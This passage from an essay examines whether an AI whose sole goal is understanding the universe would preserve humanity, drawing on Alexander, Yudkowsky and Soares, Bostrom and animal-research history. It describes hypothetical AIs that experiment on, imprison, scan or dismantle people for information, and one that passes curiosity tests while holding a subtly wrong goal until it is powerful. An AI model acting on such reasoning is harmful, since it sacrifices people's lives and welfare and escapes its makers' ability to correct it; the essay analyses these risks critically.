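Readers of the essay raised two objections that are more fundamental. One reader pointed out that the only way to learn more digits of pi is to keep computing them. By the essay's reasoning, an AI that wanted to learn as much as possible would build ever larger computers to do this, and it could use the atoms in people's bodies to build them.

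The author replied that a superintelligent AI must value learning about increasingly complex things, so it would prefer humanity to pi. Kolmogorov complexity supports the premise that humanity is more complex than pi, since a short program can print pi but not the history of France. But static has the highest Kolmogorov complexity, so an AI that simply preferred complex things would choose static over both.

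The author therefore needs a measure that ranks people above both pi and static. One candidate is logical depth, which the physicist Charles Bennett proposed in the 1980s. It is roughly how long the shortest program that produces something takes to run. Static is shallow because its shortest program just prints it. A living thing may well be deep, because billions of years of evolution went into it. But logical depth doesn't favour things that already exist, and a computer could produce something deeper than people by running for a long time.

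The other objection, raised by a reader, is that the most interesting things are those someone creates to be interesting. Things that merely happen to exist weren't designed to be, so an AI could make something better, and humanity would be a relic like the rocks. Patel made much the same point when he told Musk that people are less interesting than what an AI could turn them into.

An agent can learn from something it designed itself. Rule 30 surprises even people who know the rule by heart, and an agent can build an encryption device whose output it can't guess. But an agent can't learn facts about the rest of the world from things it made up, just as a novelist can't learn about Portugal by writing about an invented country.

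The objection fails for one kind of AI. The reader who raised it made an exception for purposes that refer to humanity or the past. An AI that wanted to know what actually happened in this universe, including how it came to exist, could not use a substitute. Musk's phrase "understand the universe" could mean that, or it could mean finding the laws of physics, for which people are no more useful than any other objects.

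The essay's reason for thinking that an AI would want to learn at all is also weak. The author assumes that a superintelligence will have achieved most of its other goals, which leaves learning as its core incentive, and adds that knowledge gives power. But an agent that wants knowledge for power needs less knowledge once it has achieved the goals it wanted power for.

### How much the next person adds

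Even if an AI did want to know about actual people, it would learn less from each additional person. With genomes, we can measure how quickly this happens by counting DNA letters.

A human genome is about 3.1 billion letters long, and each letter is one of four, so storing it takes 2 bits per letter, or about 6.2 billion bits. In 2015 the 1000 Genomes Project, which sequenced the DNA of 2,504 people, reported that a typical genome differs from the standard reference at 4.1 to 5 million sites. To record one difference, the AI needs its distance from the previous difference and the new letter, which together take about 12.5 bits. A second genome therefore adds about 56 million bits, less than 1 per cent of the first.

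Relatives' genomes add far less information. If the AI already has both parents' genomes, it can describe their child's by listing roughly 70 new mutations and about 70 places where the child's DNA switches between the two copies that a parent carries.

| Genome | New information |
|---|---|
| The first person | 6,200,000,000 bits |
| An unrelated second person | 56,000,000 bits |
| A child whose parents are both on file | About 5,000 bits |

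Around 130 million children are born each year. If their parents' genomes were already stored, the children's genomes would add about 80 gigabytes a year, which fits on a phone.

People differ much more in what they remember. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that a person accumulates about a billion bits of usable memory in a lifetime, roughly 18 times the difference between two genomes. By that estimate, eight billion people hold eight billion billion bits. An AI that took in a billion bits a second would need about 250 years to collect the memories people already have, and it would never catch up, because people form new ones at over 3 billion bits a second. Landauer's figure is rough, but memory is the strongest argument that people could supply an AI with information endlessly.

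Yet three high-definition cameras pointed at the sea produce more raw data than that, so people have no advantage over waves if the number of bits is what counts. If regularities matter instead, many memories repeat each other, since millions of people remember the same songs and wars. An opinion poll of 1,000 people is accurate to about 3 percentage points. Halving that margin takes 4,000 people, and halving it again takes 16,000. Someone who wants to know how people in general behave therefore learns very little from adding the eighth billion people to the sample.

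People with rare abilities are an exception. If one person in 100 million has some remarkable ability, about 80 people alive have it, and a random sample of a million would have only a 1 per cent chance of including any of them. An AI that cared about extremes would want a large population.

Culture and inventions are the other exception, because a new invention hasn't appeared before. Schmidhuber asked on the Lex Fridman Podcast who would have predicted 200 years ago that people would make money as YouTube bloggers. He thinks people constantly invent new jobs because they want to play, which suggests that people may be harder to understand fully than he allows. But an invention teaches an AI only what the AI hadn't already thought of. Chess masters used to discover new openings without engines, and now they use engines to look for them. An AI might still be surprised by which inventions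 people adopted, long after the inventions themselves had stopped surprising it.

### Whether AI needs fresh human data

Some people think AI will need humanity for a more practical reason, because models learn from human writing and get worse when they learn from their own. For example, suppose a model learns from 1,000 sentences, one of which contains a rare word. If it then writes 1,000 sentences, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing the word, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them will. In that case, a second model that learns only from those sentences will never use the word, and neither will later models that learn only from the second model's output.

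Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, showed this with a small language model. They trained it on Wikipedia text, trained the next version on its output, and repeated the process. Later versions became worse at predicting real text. By the ninth, a prompt about medieval architecture led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. But when the researchers kept a tenth of the original text in every round, the models got only slightly worse.

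In practice, developers can keep the old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data in each round with keeping it and adding the new data. In a simple statistical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if new data replaces old. If the data accumulates, round n supplies 1/n of the total data and adds 1/n² as much error as the first round. The total error is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … times the first round's error, and this sum never exceeds 1.65.

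| Round | Error if new data replaces old | Error if data accumulates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

They found the same pattern in small language models, which got worse when their data was replaced but not when it accumulated.

So an archive of human writing can protect a model from collapse even if all the people who wrote it are dead, as many already are.

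Self-generated data works best when something other than the model can check it. In the 1990s, as Schmidhuber told The Hindu, an IBM program learned backgammon by playing against itself, with the rules determining who won. Language models can similarly write many solutions to a programming problem and learn from the ones that run correctly. Musk told Patel that "reality is the best verifier" and that future AIs will learn by testing their designs against the laws of physics. If he is right, the AI he wants to build will depend less on people for its training as it improves.

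In 2026, AI models, even Grok, are routinely trained on data they generate themselves, but Herrmann and Schmidhuber think models still need a way to identify in advance which data they can learn from.

damianreloaded101 argues that people would keep an AI from drifting into a loop in which it only confirms its own measures of success. An AI does need something outside itself to correct it. A telescope or a failed rocket test can do that for most subjects, and only people can do it for the subject of people.

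### People as a sample of civilisation

Another reader of *AI Needs Us?* proposed a use for human data that might outlast an AI's interest in people themselves. An AI that spreads through space may meet other AIs, and it would try to predict how they and the civilisations that built them behave by running simulations. It would need real people to calibrate those simulations, because humanity is the only civilisation anyone has found.

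The first example of anything is unusually informative. Suppose the AI wants to know what proportion of civilisations survive the invention of superintelligence, and initially considers every proportion equally likely. If humanity survives, the probability that the next civilisation will survive rises from a half to two-thirds. If a second, independent civilisation survives, it rises to three-quarters. Another thousand years of human history would not have this effect, because it would still be the history of one civilisation.

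Those thousand years would also be a poor guide to civilisations elsewhere. The AI would want to know how a species behaves before or while it builds a superintelligence. People who live alongside a superintelligence are past that stage, and its presence affects everything they do. The most useful evidence about other civilisations may therefore be human history so far, and the AI could get most of it from records, ruins and the memories of people now alive.

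The AI might never have a use for this knowledge. Schmidhuber said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that humanity may well be the first civilisation within a few hundred million light years. If so, humanity is an even rarer example of a civilisation, but there may be no others nearby whose behaviour the knowledge could help to predict.

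## What a goal of information leaves undecided about people

If people stay worth studying for as long as the AI exists, it will have a reason to keep getting data from them, but that reason determines very little about how they will live.

Suppose an AI has the resources to keep only one of two towns. In one, people live comfortably to about 85. In the other, most people have a painful disease and die at 50. The AI expects to learn a million bits from either town. If information is its only goal, it has no preference between them. If it expected to learn one more bit from the diseased town, it would keep that one.

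We can put this exactly. Let I(x) be all the information the agent expects to gain in outcome x, and let W(x) be how well people fare in it. An agent that ranks outcomes only by information has the utility function U(x) = I(x), so:

if I(x) = I(y), then U(x) = U(y), whatever W(x) and W(y) are

The agent's utility doesn't include people's welfare, W, so welfare can affect its choices only by changing the information it gets. This welfare-indifference argument applies equally to an AI that wants only titanium cubes, and it doesn't prove that people would suffer. An indifferent AI might treat people well because doing so happened to serve its goal. But two options rarely yield exactly the same amount of information, so small differences would usually decide what an information-seeking AI does, and it would accept any amount of suffering to gain one more bit.

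People's welfare does sometimes affect what an AI can learn from them. An AI that wanted to learn about music would learn more from a town whose people had time to play it. But misery is also informative, and an AI can usually learn more from two conditions than from one. Suppose it wants to know how likely people are to help a stranger and at first considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, as with the bent coin. One decision from each of eight billion comfortable people would give it about 15.8 bits. Four billion people would give it 15.3, only half a bit less. If it made the other four billion miserable, and it had no idea how misery would affect their helpfulness, they would give it another 15.3 bits. In practice it would have some idea, so they would give it less, but it would still come out ahead if they gave it more than half a bit.

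### What an interested AI might do with people

In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, Alexander points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity seldom benefits the flies. He suggests that a curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or keep people in tanks and poke at them. Even if it started with a happy society, it would eventually learn all it could from that society and try something else. He notes that scientists have built colonies of contented rats and then gone back to testing how long rats struggle before they drown.

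There are at least eight things an AI could do with people, and different meanings of "information" favour different ones.

| Treatment | What the AI would have to want |
|---|---|
| Watching people undisturbed | Information gain about how people behave when left alone |
| Managed captivity | Information gain about traits that don't depend on freedom, at low cost |
| Controlled experiments | Information gain about causes |
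| Destructive scanning | Preservation of the information people contain |
| Simulation | Compression progress, from finding the general rules of minds |
| Breeding or replacement | As much new data as possible |
| Using their matter for instruments | Information gain about something other than people |
| Neglect | Information gain or compression progress, after it understands people |

Experiments can provide information that observation alone can't. Suppose people who sing in choirs live longer. Singing may be good for them, or healthier people may be more likely to join. If both explanations predict exactly the same records, the AI would gain no information about which is true, however long it watched choirs. Sending a random half of a town to choir practice and keeping the other half away could settle the question, for a gain of up to 1 bit. The AI could use the same method to learn the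 effects of hunger or solitary confinement.

Captivity makes experiments more efficient. An AI that held people captive could give them all the same food, sleep and company, which would remove many other causes of variation in its results. If this halved the spread in those results, the AI would need only a quarter as many people to detect the same effect.

Even a goal of preserving information, which sounds kinder, could lead an AI to scan people even if the scan killed them. Biologists map an animal's brain in full detail by cutting it into thin slices. If that were also the best way to read a person's memories, an AI with this goal would have a reason to do it soon, because people forget things and eventually die.

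Simulations might replace people or only add to them. Alexander suggests that an AI could dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and then run simulations. If crude simulations took fewer resources, it might use those, with simulated people like the citizens in the computer game *SimCity*, who have little more than preferences about traffic. Detailed simulations could involve what Bostrom calls "mind crime", in which an AI mistreats conscious beings inside its own computations. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of an AI that creates simulated people to learn about human psychology and then quickly destroys them.

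Simulated people could suffer only if a computer can be conscious. Bostrom's earlier paper, *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, describes the common assumption that it can if it runs the right kind of processes. If that is true, moving the experiments into a computer might spare the original people but harm far more copies of them. One reader of the summary noted that mind crime wouldn't stop actual humans from going about their lives. An AI that wanted only information would have no preference between a conscious simulation and an unconscious one that gave the same results.

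An AI could also change people, or make something else to study. Alexander writes that after studying human flourishing for a thousand years, it might start to find sentient lizard-people more interesting. Or it might care about only one part of us. If the way fingerprints form turned out to be the most complex thing about people and their food culture the dullest, the AI might grow a trillion fingers in vats and leave people able to eat only nutrient sludge.

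People are also made of atoms that an AI could use. Bostrom calls it "infrastructure profusion" when an AI turns most of the available resources into equipment for its goal. In his best-known example about knowledge, an AI converts the solar system into computers to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. Even a modest goal can lead to this. *Superintelligence 12* explains that an agent that wants exactly ten paperclips can always do a little better by making more certain that there are ten. Similarly, an AI that seeks information still gains a little, about 0.07 bits, by going from 99 to 99.9 per cent certain of an answer.

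Schmidhuber expects an AI that has lost interest in people to leave them alone, but such an AI would have no reason to avoid building on top of them.

Alexander's own prediction combines several of these treatments. He expects a maximally curious superintelligence to scan everyone, vaporise the originals, and run many crude simulations of them and perhaps a few detailed ones. Then it would simulate a trillion other mind-like things, lose interest in all of them, and take the Earth apart to build a huge particle accelerator. So many steps are unlikely to all happen as described, and he means some of it as a joke, but none of them would conflict with the AI's goal.

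### Curiosity that almost works

Alexander gives a more worrying example of how training could go wrong. An AI might pass every test of curiosity, uncovering Mayan cities and sending probes to the moons of Neptune. Its goal might nonetheless be to know the nature and position of every atom in the solar system, weighted by how interesting people would find them. Once it was powerful enough, it could reach complete certainty by emptying the solar system, just as gluing a die to the table makes its result certain.

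Or the AI might be curious only about things that already exist. It would have no interest in what future children might do, and might ban people from having children because new people would complicate its understanding of existing ones. Alexander suspects that for most formal definitions of curiosity, something people would find very boring satisfies the definition better than people do, as static does for complexity and the encryption device does for compression progress.

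He adds, more speculatively, that getting an AI's goal slightly wrong is unusually bad when the goal is curiosity. An AI whose goal had nothing to do with people might kill them because they were in its way, while one that was interested in people in not quite the right way might keep them alive and vivisect them. This seems to me a stronger objection to Musk's plan than the prediction about the particle accelerator, because the interest that makes people more likely to survive also makes them more likely to survive as experimental subjects. How much more likely depends on what information the AI seeks, which nobody can specify yet.

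### Symmetry and eggs

Yudkowsky and Soares make a related argument about efficiency in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* (2025), on the If Anyone Builds It website. They replace truth and curiosity with symmetry because "truth" sounds so pleasant that people expect it to lead to good things.

An AI that valued symmetry might not keep people, even though they have two matching halves and make many symmetrical objects, such as car wheels. It could rearrange the atoms of a person, or of a whole civilisation, into far more symmetrical things. Even if its notion of symmetry favoured human bodies, it could clone the most symmetrical person alive instead of keeping everyone else. Storing the clones in farms would also save space and money.

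People have treated chickens in much this way. Hens are still the most efficient way to make eggs, so people keep plenty of them. Companies that mainly wanted eggs kept hens in very unpleasant conditions because that was cheapest, and farmers replaced the old breeds with faster layers. Some chickens bred for meat now grow breasts so large that they can't walk. People campaign for better conditions because they care about chickens. Startups are trying to make meat without animals, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect there would be far fewer cows if these startups succeeded.

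The comparison works better for an AI that wants something people produce, such as new sentences or inventions, than for one that wants to know what the people now alive will do, since no clone could tell it that. Yudkowsky and Soares say there is no real chance that a symmetry-loving superintelligence would keep people healthy, happy and free, and that the same arguments apply to truth. This claim is too confident if the truths are about actual people living their own lives, though they could fairly reply that an AI is unlikely to end up wanting something so specific.

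Their argument also assumes that the AI will always switch to a better option, however small the improvement. An AI that was satisfied with a reasonable supply of truths might never build the farm. But Musk's plan calls for a maximally curious AI, which would build it.

People might also be worth keeping for their varied opinions. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, also on the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence could design a range of AI minds that were more varied than people and took less energy to run. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, they consider an AI that values its own history. It might preserve human brains in amber or keep a file recording how people's atoms were arranged. Their most plausible story of human survival is that the AI's probes meet aliens who buy a copy of the file and run digital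 humans in a zoo, though it would be debatable whether everyone had died.

### One town and three definitions

A small model with invented numbers shows how much depends on what the AI counts as information. An AI has 600 units of energy to use on a town of 1,000 people, and it must choose one treatment. Watching a person takes 6 units, experimenting on one takes 12, and a destructive scan takes 3, so the AI can watch 100 people, experiment on 50 or scan 200. Each cell below shows the number of people multiplied by the bits each person yields.

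| What the AI counts | Watching | Experiments | Scanning | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 100 × 90 = 9,000 | 50 × 60 = 3,000 | 200 × 20 = 4,000 | Watching |
| Information gain about how people work | 100 × 3 = 300 | 50 × 10 = 500 | 200 × 1 = 200 | Experiments |
| Existing information preserved | 100 × 10 = 1,000 | 50 × 10 = 500 | 200 × 40 = 8,000 | Scanning |

The energy requirements, the people and the AI's abilities are the same in every row. Only the definition of information changes, and it determines whether the AI leaves people alone, experiments on them or kills them. The people it doesn't choose are safe only because it has run out of energy.

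Now suppose the AI could make its experimental subjects comfortable by spending 3 more units on each. It could then study only 40 of them, so it would do this only if comfort raised the yield per subject by more than a quarter, from 10 bits to over 12.5.

The model favors people in one respect, because the AI has to spend its energy on them. Without that requirement, an AI whose goal was information gain would spend 600 units of energy on a telescope if the telescope yielded 600 bits of information gain.

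### Whether interference would spoil the data

The best argument that such an AI would leave people free is that people behave differently in captivity. An AI trying to learn how people live when nobody interferes has to avoid interfering, just as an anthropologist would learn little about a village by taking it over. Fear and confinement would distort its results, so it might hide its instruments and let people get on with their lives.

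This protects people from captivity, as long as the AI wants to know about natural behaviour, but free people can still be very badly off. The same reasoning rules out help, because curing a disease, stopping a war or relieving a famine would spoil the data as surely as causing one. Musk says he wants an age of plenty with no shortage of goods or services, but an AI that cared about undisturbed behaviour would have a reason not to provide it.

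The AI could also leave some people alone and experiment on others. Once the undisturbed group was large enough for comparison, the AI would learn more by experimenting on another person than by adding them to that group. If people already knew that a superintelligence existed, that knowledge would already have disturbed their behaviour, so the AI would lose less information by interfering further.

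Giving the AI the same curiosity as people wouldn't solve this. People like stories about war, betrayal and murder, and few novels describe a town where nothing goes wrong. An AI with the same tastes might keep some poverty and disease around to see how people coped.

### Keeping the chance to learn later

Another reply is that an AI that destroys people can't reverse that decision. Economists developed this argument to decide when to protect wild land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered land whose value when wild is uncertain and whose development can't be undone. If people will learn more about that value later, they have an extra reason to leave the land alone for now. The OECD calls this quasi-option value and says it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more.

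The arithmetic for an AI deciding whether to keep people is the same as for the gamble and the tip. Suppose taking the Earth apart to build instruments is worth 60 to it, and keeping people is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing. If it had to decide now, it would take the 60, because keeping people is worth only 50 on average. But if it will learn the true value in a century, it can wait, then keep people if they are worth 100 and dismantle the Earth if they are worth nothing. Waiting is worth ½ × 100 + ½ × 60 = 80 on average, so the chance to learn is worth 20.

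This gives an uncertain AI a good reason to hesitate, and it may be the strongest protection that a goal of information provides. But people still have only a 50 per cent chance of surviving the end of the century. If the AI loses more than 20 by going a hundred years without the instruments, it won't wait. In *Information and the concept of option value*, Hanemann (1989) shows that this kind of option value can't exceed the value of information in the decision as a whole. It therefore disappears once the AI expects to learn nothing that could change its mind.

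Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that the original argument also assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption may not hold for people. Dissecting some people might show an AI how much humans can teach it. Destruction would then provide information, which would weaken the case for waiting.

The AI also doesn't have to keep everyone alive. It could preserve much of its chance to study human beings later by keeping 10,000 people, one in every 800,000 now alive. It would lose most cultures and nearly all rare abilities, so it might want a larger sample, but it could keep that sample in captivity. If the AI thought it could rebuild people from stored genomes and scans, it might not regard killing them as irreversible. Option value therefore gives the AI a reason to keep some people alive for some time. It gives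 the AI a reason to leave them free only if the AI expects to want data about free people, and it gives hardly any reason to protect their welfare.

Alexander makes a similar argument from the point of view of the AI's makers. If Musk builds an AI that follows his orders, he can order it to be curious and tell it to stop if it starts vivisecting people. If he makes curiosity its goal from the start, he can't change that later. The ability to stop the AI would protect people better than the AI's own wish to keep its options open, but their safety would then depend on who gave the orders. Alexander also thinks letting many people give their AIs different orders is more likely to go well than choosing a single goal for the future now.

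### An AI that also cares about people

An AI need not have only one goal. Alexander calls understanding the universe an admirable goal for an AI and objects only to making it the whole safety plan. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that an AI could have other preferences that led it to treat people well.

Suppose the AI's utility is U = I + λW, where λ is the number of bits it would give up for one unit of human welfare. If λ is above zero, the AI is no longer indifferent between the two towns where it learns the same amount, but it may still experiment on people. In the invented town, suppose each person it watches adds one unit of welfare and each experimental subject subtracts one. If the AI wants information gain, watching is worth 300 + 100λ and experiments are worth 500 − 50λ, so it will prefer watching only if λ is more than about 1.33 bits.

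A smaller λ would be enough if treating people well meant giving up less information. An AI that could learn from a whole solar system might lose almost nothing by leaving people free and well fed, so even slight concern for them could be enough to protect them. Musk's point about resources is therefore more useful when combined with such concern than on its own. But people would then be safe because the AI cared about them. Its curiosity might give it another reason to keep them alive, and also a reason to experiment on them that an equally caring but less curious AI would lack.

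### Views on which information itself has worth

So far, information has mattered because an AI wants it, but some philosophers have argued that things deserve moral respect because they are information. In *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere*, Luciano Floridi argues that everything that exists has at least a little moral worth as an "information object", a bundle of properties and ways of behaving. For example, a chess player who loses a wooden pawn can use a cork instead, because the game depends on the pawn's position, its colour and the rules for moving it.

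Floridi asks why we should respect a woman called Mary after she has died. She is no longer rational or alive, so a theory in which only rational or living beings have worth can't explain why we should. He thinks her body still has some worth as an information object. He thinks the same of a database and of the two giant Buddha statues near Bamiyan in Afghanistan.

He proposes four laws: we should not cause "information entropy", we should prevent it, we should remove it, and we should protect and enrich the infosphere, the whole system of information objects. By entropy he means the destruction, pollution or depletion of these objects, which has little to do with the mathematical entropy that measures uncertainty in bits. A fair die, for example, has the highest mathematical entropy a die can have, but it isn't damaged.

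An AI that followed these laws would need a justification for destroying a forest, a person or a statue, even if it learned something by doing so. A scan of Mary wouldn't remove that need, because Mary and her scan are different objects. The laws therefore protect people and things more than a goal of acquiring information does. But other considerations can override the minimal worth of information objects, and Floridi says his theory is as reasonable as environmental ethics, which accepts culling animals. He reserves absolute respect for human dignity, an idea he takes from Kant's account of rational beings. An AI that adopted only the informational part of his theory would therefore owe a person no more than it owed a customer profile.

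Floridi also has to give strong reasons for valuing information objects for their own sake, because people don't normally do so, as the philosopher Philip Brey (2008) points out. Much of Floridi's case is that narrower theories leave too much out. But the ability to suffer is a better reason for limiting moral concern than he allows, and people may respect a corpse for the sake of the person who died or her family rather than for its own sake.

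The historian Yuval Noah Harari describes a view that offers people less. In a passage from *Homo Deus* that LitCharts quotes, he says "Dataism" holds that the universe consists of flows of data and that the value of anything depends on its contribution to data processing. Harari told Noema that authority once belonged to the gods, then to human feelings, and is now passing to data and the algorithms that analyse it. He says he isn't calling this change good.

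Dataism would value people for what they contribute to the flow of data, whether or not anyone wants to learn about them. It would value animals and machines in the same way, and a person would lose her value once a machine could do her part better. Sydney Review of Books' *A Big History of the Future* summarises Harari's forecast that people may become like Neanderthals or domesticated animals, since data could flow freely without them. A Dataist would count this as a loss only if it made the flow of data worse.

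For now, collecting data about people can help them. Harari expects people to accept constant monitoring of their bodies because it could catch a cancer as soon as the first cells multiply. He also imagines a North Korean whose bracelet registers a rise in blood pressure when he sees a picture of Kim Jong Un. A doctor could use that reading to treat him, but in Harari's example the government uses it to punish him.

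## How curious humans have treated other species

People are curious, and they have had power over other animals for thousands of years. Both sides of the argument about AI appeal to how people have used that power. When Musk explained his plan in February 2026, Patel objected that humans are trying to understand the universe but aren't helping chimpanzees spread. Musk answered that people have made protected zones for chimpanzees and could exterminate them all but have chosen not to.

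He didn't show that curiosity was the reason for that choice. When Patel asked whether this was the best people could hope for, Musk appealed to family loyalty, saying he would remind Grok to expand human consciousness because humanity is its "daddy".

Musk has also used the comparison as a warning. In Axios's *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines*, he says that when humans became much smarter than other primates, they pushed the others into very small habitats. By July 2026 he was more relaxed. When an interviewer from The Economist reminded him that he had once said people would be an AI's pet Labradors at best, he replied that Labradors are "pretty happy creatures". Labradors may be happy, but people keep them because they like them, and rarely out of curiosity.

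Schmidhuber's version of the comparison relies on indifference. He told The Hindu that people are much smarter than frogs and yet there are lots of frogs. He told BCG that people don't kill ants just because they are smarter than ants, and that all the ants on Earth weigh about as much as all the people. (Schultheiss and colleagues estimated in 2022 that ants contain about a fifth as much carbon as people do, which is still a lot of ants.)

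About two in five amphibian species are at risk of extinction, and a skin fungus that scientists may have helped to spread has wiped out dozens. From the 1930s, laboratories around the world imported African clawed frogs for pregnancy tests and later for research, and these frogs can carry the fungus without getting ill. Schmidhuber conceded to The Hindu that people have exterminated many species by accident, including some they never knew existed.

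### Chimpanzees in the wild

Jane Goodall began watching the chimpanzees of Gombe, in what is now Tanzania, in 1960. She saw them make and use tools, which many people had thought only humans could do. Gombe had about 150 chimpanzees when she arrived and about 77 in 2024, according to eTurboNews' *Tanzania’s Iconic Gombe Chimpanzees Plunge Nearly 50 Percent Since Jane Goodall’s Era*. Park officials mainly blame disease. The park covers less than 34 square kilometres, and farms and settlements surround it.

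Decades of close study didn't stop one of the world's most famous animal populations from halving, though the population might have shrunk more without the researchers. In 2008, Köndgen and colleagues reported that common human respiratory viruses had killed chimpanzees that scientists were studying in the Taï forest in Ivory Coast. They also found that the scientists' presence kept poachers away.

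There are four subspecies of chimpanzee. *Mapping suitable great ape habitat in and around the Lobéké National Park* collects estimates for each of them.

| Subspecies | Estimated number in the wild |
|---|---|
| Eastern | 181,000–256,000 |
| Central | 140,000 |
| Western | 52,800 |
| Nigeria–Cameroon | 6,000–9,000 |

These add up to about 380,000 to 458,000. *Concerted conservation actions to support chimpanzee cultures* puts the total below 460,000, down from 1 to 2 million historically, and says researchers expect it to fall by more than half over the next 75 years. Chimpanzees are hard to count, and *Human-Borne Pathogens* gives a lower range of 172,000 to 300,000.

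The western subspecies of chimpanzee lost 80 per cent of its population between 1990 and 2014, according to *Illegal Hunting and Chimpanzee Distribution in the Seringbara Region*. Musk's protected zones do exist, but national protected areas cover only 17 per cent of the western chimpanzee's range. Even on the most favourable of these figures for past and present chimpanzee numbers, the same proportional decline in humans would reduce eight billion people to about 3.7 billion.

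Musk is right that nobody decided to exterminate chimpanzees. Farmers cleared the forest for crops, companies opened mines and built roads, and poachers hunted. Few of these people were especially curious about chimpanzees, so the chimpanzees' decline is weak evidence of how a curious species treats what it studies. But it shows what can happen to an interesting species when someone wants its land for something else. An AI that sought only information would not need to farm the land, but it might want it for power stations or telescopes.

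### Chimpanzees in American laboratories

The American research colonies began with chimpanzees taken from the wild. Hunters killed many adults to capture their infants, the disease ecologist Peter Walsh points out in Scientific American's *NIH to Retire All Research Chimpanzees*. In 1986 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, started a breeding programme because scientists wanted chimpanzees for AIDS research.

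Chimpanzees turned out to be a poor model of the disease. According to *The beginning of the end for chimpanzee experiments*, the research produced no clinically useful results. NIH stopped the breeding in 1995 and made the halt permanent in 2007. The cost of care was a large part of the reason, since captive chimpanzees live for 30 to 45 years on average.

The inquiry that led to the end of the research began with a dispute over where to keep a group of chimpanzees. In 2010, NIH planned to move them from Alamogordo, New Mexico, where nobody did invasive research on them, to a centre in Texas where scientists could use them again. The move would have saved $2 million a year. Campaigners, primate experts and New Mexico's governor objected, and three senators asked for a study of whether science still needed chimpanzees.

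The Institute of Medicine's *Chimpanzees in Biomedical and Behavioral Research* (2011) counted 937 chimpanzees available for research in the United States, of which the government supported 612. Only 53 of NIH's more than 94,000 active projects used them. The committee concluded that most current biomedical research on chimpanzees was unnecessary. It made a possible exception for a few antibody drugs already in development, and it split evenly on whether developing a preventive vaccine for hepatitis C required chimpanzees.

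In 2013, NIH decided to retire about 310 chimpanzees and keep 50 for possible future research. Two years later, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2015) classified captive chimpanzees as endangered, as it already did wild ones. From September 2015, scientists needed a permit for any research that could harm a chimpanzee, and they could get one only if the work would benefit the species. That November, NIH (2015) decided to retire the remaining 50.

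### What ended the experiments

Experiments on chimpanzees seem to have ended mainly because they had become less useful to science. Francis Collins, the director of NIH, said in 2015 that the need for the research had "essentially shrunk to zero". NIH had received one application to use chimpanzees since 2013, and the applicants had withdrawn it. Researchers could get the same information in other ways, such as from genetically modified mice and experiments on cells.

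The Fish and Wildlife Service listed captive chimpanzees as endangered in response to a petition, and by November 2015 nobody had applied to it for a permit. The new rule may have deterred some applicants, and NIH gave it as one of two reasons for ending its chimpanzee research, but by then there was little research left for the rule to prevent.

Concern for the animals had a larger effect because it changed what counted as a need. NIH had asked only whether chimpanzees were scientifically necessary. The Institute of Medicine replied that research on such close relatives of humans had to be valuable enough to offset its "moral costs". Under its criteria, biomedical scientists could use chimpanzees only if no other method would work, if they couldn't ethically do the study on people, and if doing without chimpanzees would significantly slow or prevent important progress against a serious disease.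 Few studies on mice would pass this test. Under a looser test, hepatitis research might well have continued, since it accounted for 44 of the 110 chimpanzee projects NIH funded between 2001 and 2010.

Concern mattered even more once the research was over. Laboratories usually kill mice when an experiment ends, and killing several hundred unwanted chimpanzees would have been much cheaper than feeding them for decades. *Research Chimpanzees May Get a Break* (de Waal, 2012) describes the same problem in the Netherlands and Japan. Both countries banned their chimpanzee experiments and ruled out killing the animals, so they had to find expensive homes for them, including for some that had HIV or hepatitis C.

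The United States sent its chimpanzees to Chimp Haven, a sanctuary in Louisiana. The last 21 from Alamogordo arrived in the months before April 2025, according to Michigan Public's *Aging former research chimps move to Chimp Haven* (2025). Another died during the move, probably because of the anaesthetic. Two of the arrivals, Al and Kamaka, were born in the wild and were in their fifties. As far as the sanctuary knew, they had never lived with females in captivity. A few of NIH's chimpanzees were still in Texas, some because they had bonded with a companion too frail to travel.

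According to *Developmental trajectory of the corpus callosum from infancy to the juvenile stage*, NIH also paid for a public collection of chimpanzee brains and brain scans after it ended the research. An AI that wanted to preserve information would have a reason to keep the scans, but no reason to build a sanctuary like Chimp Haven for animals it had finished studying.

Some people who wanted to help chimpanzees opposed the decision. Walsh was using captive chimpanzees to develop an Ebola vaccine for wild ones, and he complained that NIH had backed out the first time anyone asked it to give something back. NIH said it would continue to support research on other primates.

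### The last great auks

The great auk was a large flightless seabird of the North Atlantic. For centuries, sailors and hunters killed it in enormous numbers for its meat, oil and feathers. One of its last refuges was Geirfuglasker, an islet off Iceland whose cliffs and rough surf usually kept people away. In 1830 the islet sank during a volcanic eruption, and the surviving birds moved to Eldey, a nearby island that was easier to reach.

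About 50 great auks lived on Eldey in 1835. The species was by then so rare that museums and private collectors wanted skins and eggs before it died out, and dealers paid fishermen to get them. In the summer of 1844, men working for a dealer landed on Eldey, found a pair with an egg and strangled both adults. The egg broke. These are the last great auks known to have been killed, though someone may have seen one off Newfoundland in 1852.

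Hunters had almost wiped out the species before collectors took much interest in it, so scientific curiosity wasn't the main cause of its extinction. But collectors took some of the last birds because so few were left. Suppose a collector values a skin at 100 and another year of watching the bird alive at 20. If nobody else can reach the bird, he does best to watch it for a year and then kill it, for a total of 120. But if there is a 50 per cent chance that a rival will take it first, waiting is worth only 20 + ½ × 100 = 70, which is less than the 100 he gets by killing it now.

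An AI with no rivals would not have to hurry, but the trillions of competing AIs that Schmidhuber imagines might have to if they valued what they could get from people's bodies or brains.

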